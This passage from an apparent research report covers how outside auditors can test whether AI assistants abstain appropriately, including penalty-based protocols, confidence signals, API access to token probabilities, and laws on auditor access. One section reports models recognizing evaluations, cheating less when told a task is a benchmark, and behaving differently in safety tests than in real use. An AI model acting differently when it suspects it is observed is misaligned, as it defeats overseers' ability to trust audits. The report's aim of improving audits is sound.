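An auditor can reduce this uncertainty by forcing the assistant to answer the same question several times and recording how often it is right. If the forced answers keep changing, there is no single answer that the assistant withheld. Zong and colleagues asked for an abstention and a best guess in the same reply, which links the guess more closely to the abstention. But this changes the prompt, and an assistant may abstain more readily when it can still show its guess.

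### Finding the questions near the cut-off

To avoid the flaw in the outcome test, the auditor needs questions on which the assistant is close to undecided. The auditor can find them by asking each question ten times and selecting those that the assistant sometimes answers and sometimes declines. The accuracy of forced answers to these questions estimates the cut-off. This works poorly when decisions are as unstable as OLMo 3's were in Moon's repeated runs, because more than half the questions would count as near the cut-off, and their average accuracy could again hide a wide spread.

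If the assistant responds to stated penalties, the auditor can instead compare its replies at several penalties. If it answers a question at a penalty of 1 but declines at 3, its answer should have between a 50% and 75% chance of being right. The auditor can check this without forcing an answer, because the assistant already gave one at the lower penalty. The table shows the accuracy to expect from a compliant assistant, with invented figures for two faulty ones.

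| Group of questions | Compliant and calibrated | Overconfident | No usable confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered at penalty 1, declined at 3 | 50–75% | 35% | 60% |
| Answered at penalty 3, declined at 9 | 75–90% | 50% | 60% |
| Answered at penalty 9 | above 90% | 70% | 60% |

As the penalty rises, the overconfident assistant drops its worst answers first, so recalibration could help it. The assistant with no usable confidence also abstains more, but the answers it drops are no worse than those it keeps. An assistant that ignores the penalty would leave the first two groups almost empty.

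### How many answers an auditor needs

If the true accuracy near the cut-off is *p*, an estimate within *d* of it at 95% confidence takes about

1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

independent answers. For an accuracy of 75% and a margin of 5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.1875/0.0025, or about 290. The range of penalties that remains possible is wider than the margin suggests:

| True accuracy | Answers for ±5 points | Penalties still possible | Answers for ±2 points | Penalties still possible |
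|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 2,401 | 0.92 to 1.08 |
| 75% | 289 | 2.3 to 4.0 | 1,801 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| 90% | 139 | 5.7 to 19 | 865 | 7.3 to 11.5 |

At a threshold of 90%, a margin of error of 5 points is nearly useless, because the penalty could be anywhere from 6 to 18. All these figures count only questions near the cut-off. If one question in ten is near it, getting 290 such answers takes about 2,900 questions. Asking the same question again doesn't add to the count.

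Fewer questions are enough to test whether abstention rises with the penalty, because the auditor can compare responses to the same question at different penalties. Suppose an auditor asks the same 300 questions at a penalty of 1 and again at a penalty of 9. If the assistant switches from answering to abstaining on 30 questions and the other way on 10, abstention has risen by 6.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

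### A short audit protocol

An auditor without access to the model's internals could proceed as follows:

1. Write about 1,000 new questions with checkable answers on the subject of interest. Before collecting any replies, decide which ones will count as right, wrong or withheld.
2. Ask each question five times in separate conversations without mentioning a scoring rule.
3. Ask it twice more with an instruction never to abstain.
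4. State penalties of 1, 3 and 9, each in two equivalent wordings: points lost for an error and credit for abstaining.
5. Repeat the penalty of 3 with a request for a short reply.
6. Mix the order of all these prompts, so that an update to the product during the audit affects them equally.
7. Have a second grader classify a sample of the replies, and check disagreements by hand.

The audit takes 14,000 replies. Kalai and colleagues' experiment on four frontier models cost about 1.6 cents per answer, including the consistency checks. At that rate, the audit would cost a little over $200, excluding human labour.

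The assistant should abstain more often as the penalty rises within each wording, and about equally often under equivalent wordings at the same penalty. If wording affects abstention more than the penalty does, as it did for Moon's small models, the assistant has no single threshold for the auditor to report. The auditor can use the same replies for the monotonicity test described earlier.

The second grader matters because, for one reasoning model, Moon's main grader classified 20% of replies as abstentions, while the simpler phrase rule classified 1% that way. Moon recommends repeating important comparisons with a second validated method of classifying replies.

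Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. The replies to the prompts without a rule in step 2 therefore give the better estimate of how the assistant treats its users. The replies from step 4 show whether a customer could change that treatment by stating a penalty.

### Bad calibration or a bad rule

Suppose an assistant gets 60% of its answers right at a stated threshold of 75%. It may estimate that each answer has an 80% chance of being right and apply the threshold correctly. Or it may correctly estimate the chance at 60% and answer anyway. The replies and the harm to users are the same in both cases, but the developer would have to fix the assistant's confidence estimates in the first and its use of the threshold in the second.

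In Wang and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next had almost the same normalized scores under high penalties, −0.795 and −0.790. When software applied the optimal rule to their stated confidence, DeepSeek's score rose to −0.115 but Qwen's only to −0.369. Poor use of stated confidence therefore accounted for more of DeepSeek's loss than of Qwen's, and overstated confidence accounted for more of Qwen's. An auditor who saw only answers and abstentions would have had no reason to distinguish the two models. Even this comparison assumes that the confidence the models state is the confidence they have.

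Abstention rates also don't show how well a model decides when to answer. At a threshold of 0.75, Moon's OLMo 3 checkpoints abstained on 48% to 70% of questions and the Tulu 3 checkpoints on only 5% or 6%, yet all of them scored below the baseline. When forced to answer, the 12 checkpoints in the study were right only 35% to 61% of the time. A negative score could therefore come from knowing little or from deciding badly, and Moon concludes that the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

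Varying the penalty can sometimes distinguish overconfidence from indifference to the penalty. The assistant that believes it has an 80% chance will start abstaining when the penalty exceeds 4, while the one that ignores the rule will keep answering. Rising abstention with low accuracy on the questions answered, the pattern in Kalai and colleagues' four frontier models, suggests overconfidence. But an assistant that is 99% sure of every answer should keep answering at every penalty up to 99. If abstention doesn't change over that range, extreme overconfidence is as plausible as indifference, and the auditor needs some measure of the assistant's confidence to tell which it is.

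### Models that recognize a test

An audit shows how an assistant behaves in ordinary use only if the assistant treats the auditor as it would a user, which is becoming harder to assume. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

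A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic's automated audit linked this suspicion to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much behavior changed, or in which direction.

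In an outside test described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed. This was a quick, tentative experiment on a single task.

The content of such a line may matter more than the word "benchmark". Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they compared did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in similar situations from real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rate in opposite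 directions.

These experiments tested agents carrying out tasks, and none measured abstention on factual questions. But they raise a problem for the protocol above, because a prompt that states a penalty for errors also reveals what the auditor is measuring. An assistant might abstain carefully in the audit and still guess when a user asks about a drug dose. It might instead guess more often in the audit than in a real conversation, because a bare trivia question resembles the benchmarks that reward guessing.

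The auditor can look for such effects by placing the same questions inside ordinary requests, such as a request for a short speech that mentions the year a bridge opened. If the assistant abstains at a different rate there, the quiz results don't describe its normal behavior. If the rates match, the assistant may still have recognized both as tests. Comparing an audit with real conversations, as Hsu and Arnesen did, requires usage records that the developer holds and an outside auditor normally can't see.

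## Which signals of confidence an outside auditor can obtain

An auditor needs a measure of confidence separate from the decision to answer to tell an overconfident assistant from one that ignores the penalty. Anyone with an account can ask an assistant how confident it is, or repeat a question and count how often the answers agree. An auditor can get token probabilities only if the company's interface returns them. The developer of a closed model usually keeps its full reasoning and hidden states private.

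### Verbal confidence

An auditor can ask for a confidence figure with one extra message. The auditor should send it after the assistant has answered, because asking in the original prompt can change how often the assistant abstains, as it did for GPT-5-mini in Zong and colleagues' tests.

The figure can be far too high. On Humanity's Last Exam, Wang and colleagues found calibration errors between 47 and 85 points across ten models at penalties of 10 and above. They also removed each model's least confident answers in steps and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers across the steps. The last column gives this average, which rises with both the model's overall accuracy and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

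| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Average accuracy as the least confident answers drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 50 points | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | 47 points | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 58 points | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 74 points | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 84 points | 5% |

This test is especially unfavorable to the models because most of their answers are wrong, which makes anything but low confidence a large error. Still, an auditor who trusted GPT-4.1-mini's 91% confidence would expect about nine in ten of its answers to be right.

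Recalibration can lower such figures, but it can't fix a poor ranking of answers. In Kumaran and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment, verbal confidence ranked answers only a little better than chance. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that verbal confidence is often better calibrated than raw token probabilities in models tuned on human preferences. The two findings are compatible because calibration and ranking quality are separate properties.

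### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

Repeating a question also needs no special access. The auditor has to decide which replies count as the same answer, and semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues introduced, does this by meaning. Suppose an assistant answers each of these two questions ten times:

| | Capital of France | Birthplace of a minor novelist |
|---|---|---|
| 4 replies | "Paris" | "Lyon" |
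| 3 replies | "It's Paris" | "Nice" |
| 3 replies | "The capital is Paris" | "Metz" |
| Entropy of the wordings | 1.57 bits | 1.57 bits |
| Entropy of the meanings | 0 bits | 1.57 bits |

Entropy measures how widely the replies spread. For groups with shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the groups. Shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.53 + 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.57 bits, and a single group gives zero. When replies are grouped by wording, the two questions look equally uncertain. Once software puts the three versions of "Paris" into one group, only the question about the novelist's birthplace looks uncertain.

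The software groups two replies if each implies the other. "Lyon, near the cathedral" implies "Lyon", but not vice versa, so a strict grouping separates them and raises the entropy even though the replies are compatible. Because entropy is not a probability of being right, an auditor who wants to apply a threshold of 0.75 still needs labelled questions to measure how often answers at each level of entropy are correct.

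Asking a question ten times gives only a coarse estimate of how consistently an assistant answers it. If an assistant gives its most common answer 74% of the time, all ten replies will still match in about one set out of twenty. At the 1.6 cents per answer from Kalai and colleagues' experiment, ten replies to each of 1,000 questions would cost about $160, plus the cost of grouping the replies.

The companies have also been removing the controls that researchers use for such tests. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude. The interface returns one reply per request and ignores the seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable. It also rejects any temperature below 1 for Claude 4.7 and later models. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, and at zero the model always picks the most probable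 one. Google (2026) deprecated its temperature setting in July.

A fixed temperature of 1 lets an auditor estimate a hidden probability by counting, because the model picks each token about as often as its probability implies. To estimate P(True) without token probabilities, the auditor shows the assistant its answer 100 times, asks "true or false?" and records the share of "true" replies. The margin of error is up to 10 percentage points. At the same price, each question costs about $1.60. If the assistant reasons before replying, the count reflects the whole process, including any doubt that arose during the reasoning.

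### Which companies disclose token probabilities

Interfaces that return token probabilities give them as logarithms, or "logprobs". A logprob of −0.105 means 90%. In late 2026 few of the leading closed models return them:

| Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
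| Anthropic's Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No |
| Google's Gemini 3 models | No |
| Google's Gemini 4 models, through the Interactions interface | No |
| Models with published weights, such as DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo | Yes, for anyone who runs them, and through some hosting companies |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide that predates GPT-6.2, tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless the reasoning effort is "none". Astra and 6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so they can't return the probabilities. OpenAI's interface reference still lists token probabilities as an optional output, so an auditor could easily assume that every model can return them.

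Requests for token probabilities can fail even when the API supports them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users found that GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 could all return the probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives often ended in a server error. If an auditor is measuring P(True) and the model chooses "false" with a probability of 60%, the auditor then learns only that "true" had a probability of at most 40%.

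Anthropic's compatible interface ignores requests for token probabilities and always returns an empty field. Its documentation refers developers to the company's native interface for several missing features, such as guaranteed output formats and summaries of Claude's thinking, but doesn't list token probabilities among them.

Google gave developers access to Gemini's token probabilities and later withdrew it. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* announced the feature on Google's cloud platform in July 2025, saying the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that requests that had worked the day before now produced an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug and was told that it was intended and that no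 Gemini 3 model returns token probabilities any longer. LossFunctionary got a similar reply in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* about Google's newer Interactions API, which gives developers only the single best answer.

Gemini 2.5 was the remaining option for auditors, though users disagreed about whether it still worked. In September, Google limited the 2.5 models to existing users. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash have gone to newer models since December 1. An auditor who repeats an old test under either name will therefore be measuring a different model.

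In November, Google launched a different product, Gemini Decision 1, which the company describes as giving fast, calibrated decisions on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. It could provide a useful second opinion on an assistant's answers, but its confidence doesn't measure Gemini 4's confidence in an answer Gemini 4 has given, such as a drug dose.

When a model's weights are published, an auditor doesn't have to depend on the developer. Kumaran and colleagues got token probabilities for DeepSeek and Qwen from the hosting company Together.ai, and ran Gemma themselves. Moon recorded the exact published version of every model, so another researcher can repeat the measurements years later. But an audit of published weights may not describe a chatbot built on them, because the chatbot may add a system prompt, a search engine or a router.

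### Why a probable sentence need not be true

Suppose a model writes "The bridge opened in 1932" and the interface returns these probabilities:

| Token | The | bridge | opened | in | 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 90% | 60% | 95% | 70% |

The product of the token probabilities is 18%. Most of the uncertainty in that figure concerns how to phrase the sentence, so it isn't the probability the model gives to the claim being true. The 70% on "1932" is closer to what the auditor wants, but it is still the probability of a token given the four words before it. Some of the other 30% may belong to "the", as in "in the early 1930s", which is consistent with 1932.

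A token's probability can also be higher than the probability that the answer is true. If many people wrongly believe that an event happened in 1932, a model trained on the web may give that year a probability of 95%. In a short story that has already mentioned 1932 twice, the year may get 99% even if the model would give another date in a quiz. Token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, so they track truth only to the extent that the prompt and the training make true text the likely continuation.

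Post-training weakens the link between the probability a model assigns to an answer and the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a model enters post-training with 60% on one answer and 40% on another, and these are the right chances. If only right answers earn a point, choosing answers in those proportions earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points per question, while always giving the more likely answer earns 0.60. Training by reward therefore pushes the probability of that answer toward 100%, although the evidence for it hasn't changed.

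The usual KL penalty partly restrains the model by pulling it toward the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the answer's average reward and *β* is the strength of that pull, then rescales the results to total 100%. With *β* = 0.1, a 60% answer ends up at 92% and an 80% answer at 99.9%. The answers keep their order and much of the original information, since dividing both log-odds by 5.6 brings them back to about 61% and 79%. This fits a finding Moon recalls from Kadavath and colleagues, that models trained by reward looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted a single temperature.

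In Moon's own measurements on multiple-choice questions, the gap between the probability models gave their chosen option and their accuracy was 9 points larger after the stage of training on preferences between replies than before it. The comparison is observational, so 9 points is a typical difference for similar open models, not a constant that an auditor can subtract from GPT-6's figures.

Hidden reasoning can also make the token probabilities of a visible reply misleading. Suppose a model reasons its way to 1932 in seven tries out of ten and to 1930 in the other three. The final reply only copies the year the reasoning settled on, so that year gets 99% in either case. An auditor who sees the probabilities of one reply will record near-certainty, while one who repeats the question will see the 70–30 split. Agreement among repeated answers is therefore the better signal for a reasoning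 model, even when token probabilities are available.

It also makes OpenAI's remaining disclosure less useful. GPT-6.1 Terra can return probabilities only with reasoning off, but its default setting is medium effort. The auditor would be measuring confidence in a mode that customers get only if they turn reasoning off.

### Reasoning and hidden states

A model's written reasoning can show doubt that its final reply leaves out, such as a guess between two candidate years. Anyone who runs a model with published weights can read all of its reasoning. Anthropic's native interface can return a summary of Claude's thinking, but the summary may omit the doubt an auditor is looking for. OpenAI's interface can return an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which a developer can send back with the next request but cannot read.

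The length of a model's reasoning may indicate its uncertainty even when the text is hidden. Wang and colleagues cite 2025 work that found length to be a simple signal of uncertainty in reasoning models. Google's Interactions interface reports the number of tokens a model used for thinking, so an outsider can collect this at no extra charge. However, a long calculation takes many tokens even when every step is certain, and the effort setting changes the count for every question. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing similar questions at the same effort setting.

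A model's written reasoning can mislead an auditor about its confidence. The model may argue confidently for a guess or list objections by default. The written reasoning may also be an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer.

To use hidden states, an auditor needs the weights or the developer's help, enough hardware to run the model, and a probe trained on labelled answers to similar questions. The table lists ranking figures from the experiments already described. The tests differ in difficulty and format, so a gap of a few hundredths between rows means little.

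| Signal | Extra work per question | Ranking quality | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | One message | 0.53–0.60 | Kumaran and colleagues, four models, multiple choice |
| Verbal confidence | One message | 0.71 | Wu, Liu and colleagues, GPT-5, very hard math |
| Semantic entropy | About ten replies, plus grouping | 0.79 | Farquhar and colleagues, average of 30 combinations |
| Token probability | None | 0.63–0.75 | Kumaran and colleagues, the same four models |
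| P(True) | One query | 0.85–0.88 | Moon, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, short factual questions |
| Probe on hidden states | A trained probe | 0.83–0.95 | Orgad and colleagues, two of the models, three tasks |

P(True) does well here partly because the model judges a finished answer. Moon also tested P(IK), for which the model is asked whether it knows the answer before it gives one. Per 100 abstentions, choosing by P(IK) would have withheld about 6 more right answers than the models' own decisions did, and choosing by P(True) about 7 fewer. The P(IK) result could be due to chance. An auditor who can ask about confidence only once per question should probably ask after the model has answered.

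### What an auditor would be measuring

All of this assumes that a model has an internal confidence to find. The threshold rule requires one confidence number per answer, and both Moon's definition of compliance and Wang and colleagues' consistency measure assume the model has one. Such a number would be convenient for the rule, but that is not evidence that a network computes it.

In Kumaran and colleagues' tests, token probability and verbal confidence each added information that the other lacked. If every signal were a noisy reading of a single underlying level of confidence, a good reading should leave little for the others to add. An auditor therefore has good reason to treat the signals as separate, partial readings and to report which one a figure comes from.

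On another view, a model's confidence is measured by what it does when something is at stake, rather than by the readings. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in *Truth and Probability* (1926) measuring how strongly people believe something by the bets they would accept. On this view, an assistant that answers when the penalty for an error is 3 and abstains when it is 9 has a confidence between 75% and 90%, whatever number it writes when asked. This measure suits an auditor because users are affected by the assistant's decisions, not by its self-description. It is also harder to fake by training the assistant to use particular phrases.

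The trouble is that a bet reveals a belief only if one already knows how the bettor treats gains and losses. Kumaran and colleagues separate these in their model of abstention, which has one stage that forms confidence and another that applies a policy. In simplified form, the chance of abstaining is

1/(1 + e^((*C* − *T*)/*τ*)),

where *C* is confidence, *T* is the cut-off and *τ* describes how gradual the change is. Only the difference between *C* and *T* affects the result. An assistant with 80% confidence and a cut-off of 70% behaves exactly like one with 90% confidence and a cut-off of 80%.

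RiskEval shows how misleading it can be to treat a model's answers as bets when its policy for answering is unknown. If GPT-5-nano's answers at a penalty of 100 were bets, they would imply that it was nearly certain of them, but most were wrong and its average stated confidence was 51%. It seems far more likely that the penalty had little influence on its decision to answer. Wang and colleagues do note, however, that a model's true internal probability might fit that decision better than its stated confidence does.

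Economists have a way to keep attitudes to error from affecting such bets. The auditor has the model choose between one point if its answer is right and a lottery with a 70% chance of one point. Neither option carries a penalty, so models with the same confidence should choose alike, however cautious they are. The auditor repeats the offer with other lotteries to find the probability at which the model switches. This method still assumes that the model tries to win the point and can compare the two probabilities. Moon's small models might well fail to do so, since they responded little when the prompt supplied the probability.

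The better measure depends on what the auditor wants to know. To predict how users will fare, the auditor should observe when the assistant answers or abstains under stakes similar to those users face. To find out whether a bad decision came from the assistant misjudging what it knows or from a poor rule for when to answer, the auditor also needs at least one signal of confidence, and preferably two, collected separately from the decision. If the assistant states 95% confidence but gives three different answers in ten tries, the auditor should examine that question more closely before deciding which signal to trust.

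### The case against query-only audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the general case for giving auditors deeper access. It distinguishes three levels of access to the system itself. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers the weights and hidden states, and lets the auditor retrain the model. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the developer's test results.

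The argument for white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, is that auditors who can only query the model find failures by luck and explain them poorly. No set of questions covers everything users may ask, and an auditor who finds a failure can't see which part of the system caused it. With white-box methods, auditors can search for failures more efficiently and test explanations by changing the model. For example, a model may have learned to decline trivia questions in a quiz format but guess elsewhere. Queries would reveal this only if the auditor thought to try other formats, whereas a probe of the model's internals might show the same low confidence across formats.

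Black-box tests examine the product that people use, anyone can repeat them, and they don't depend on the developer's cooperation. Interpretability methods, by contrast, are still immature, and Lindsey and colleagues' tracing, for example, succeeded only partly. If an auditor only needs to know whether an assistant gets at least 90% of its drug answers right, testing it on a few hundred well-chosen questions will work better than any probe. The case for examining internals is strongest when the audit has to explain a failure or predict behavior in situations nobody has tested.

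Since 2024, ordinary outsiders have had less grey-box access to the leading closed models. Kumaran and colleagues could read GPT-4o's token probabilities through OpenAI's public interface, but the interface does not provide them for GPT-6 Astra. Selected evaluators, however, can get models early, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos 5.2, and researchers can inspect increasingly capable models with published weights.

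### What the law gives auditors

The EU AI Act comes closest to granting a right of access. It allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model if the company's documents are not enough to determine whether the company complies, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or further technical means, including source code. This power could plausibly cover token probabilities and hidden states.

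But only the Commission has this power, so a university group or a charity like Full Fact can't use it to demand Gemini's token probabilities. It is also uncertain whether ordinary wrong answers would justify an investigation. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health that spread at scale, so a widely used assistant that invents drug doses might qualify, but errors about novelists' birthplaces would not be enough.

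California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It focuses mainly on catastrophic risk, defined by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but the law doesn't entitle evaluators to any particular kind of access. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, and neither law requires an independent audit.

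Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 2028, which gives auditors a formal role they lack in the other two states. The auditor may not measure anything about abstention, because a firm can check whether a developer carried out its safety procedures without looking at token probabilities. The audit's usefulness for assessing assistants that guess depends on whether its scope includes the accuracy of ordinary answers and whether the auditor can ask for the data behind the developer's figures.

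### Between public queries and full access

Developers have reasons to keep a model's internals private. Token probabilities carry more information per reply than text does, and a competitor could use them to train a rival model. Weights are even harder to protect once they leave the company. An auditor checking confidence needs much less than either, because one confidence score per answer is enough to compute calibration and ranking quality.

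A developer could therefore offer approved auditors an interface that returns only P(True) for each answer, rounded to the nearest 5%. Rounding would hardly affect the ranking, but auditors could not study thresholds above 95%, so high-stakes subjects would need finer steps.

Supervised access also lets the auditor run probes on the hidden states, working on the developer's machines and taking away only the results. This protects the weights and lets the auditor choose the questions and the analysis. But it takes staff time on both sides, and the developer can see what the auditor is testing.

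The cheapest arrangement is for the developer to run the probes and the auditor to check the work. The auditor writes 2,000 new questions and keeps the answers secret. The developer returns a reply, a decision and a confidence score for each question, along with a digital fingerprint of the model version. The auditor marks the replies only after receiving all of this, so the developer can't adjust the scores to match the correct answers. The auditor then picks some questions at random and watches the developer run them again. If 5% of the scores were altered, checking 59 questions would give a 95% chance of including at least one altered score.

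Those checks work only if a rerun gives nearly the same score, which is easier to achieve with a probe on a fixed reply than with a fresh answer that uses new reasoning. They also verify the score but not which model produced it. A developer could run every probe honestly on a version that its customers never use, so the auditor has to compare the replies with those of the public product.
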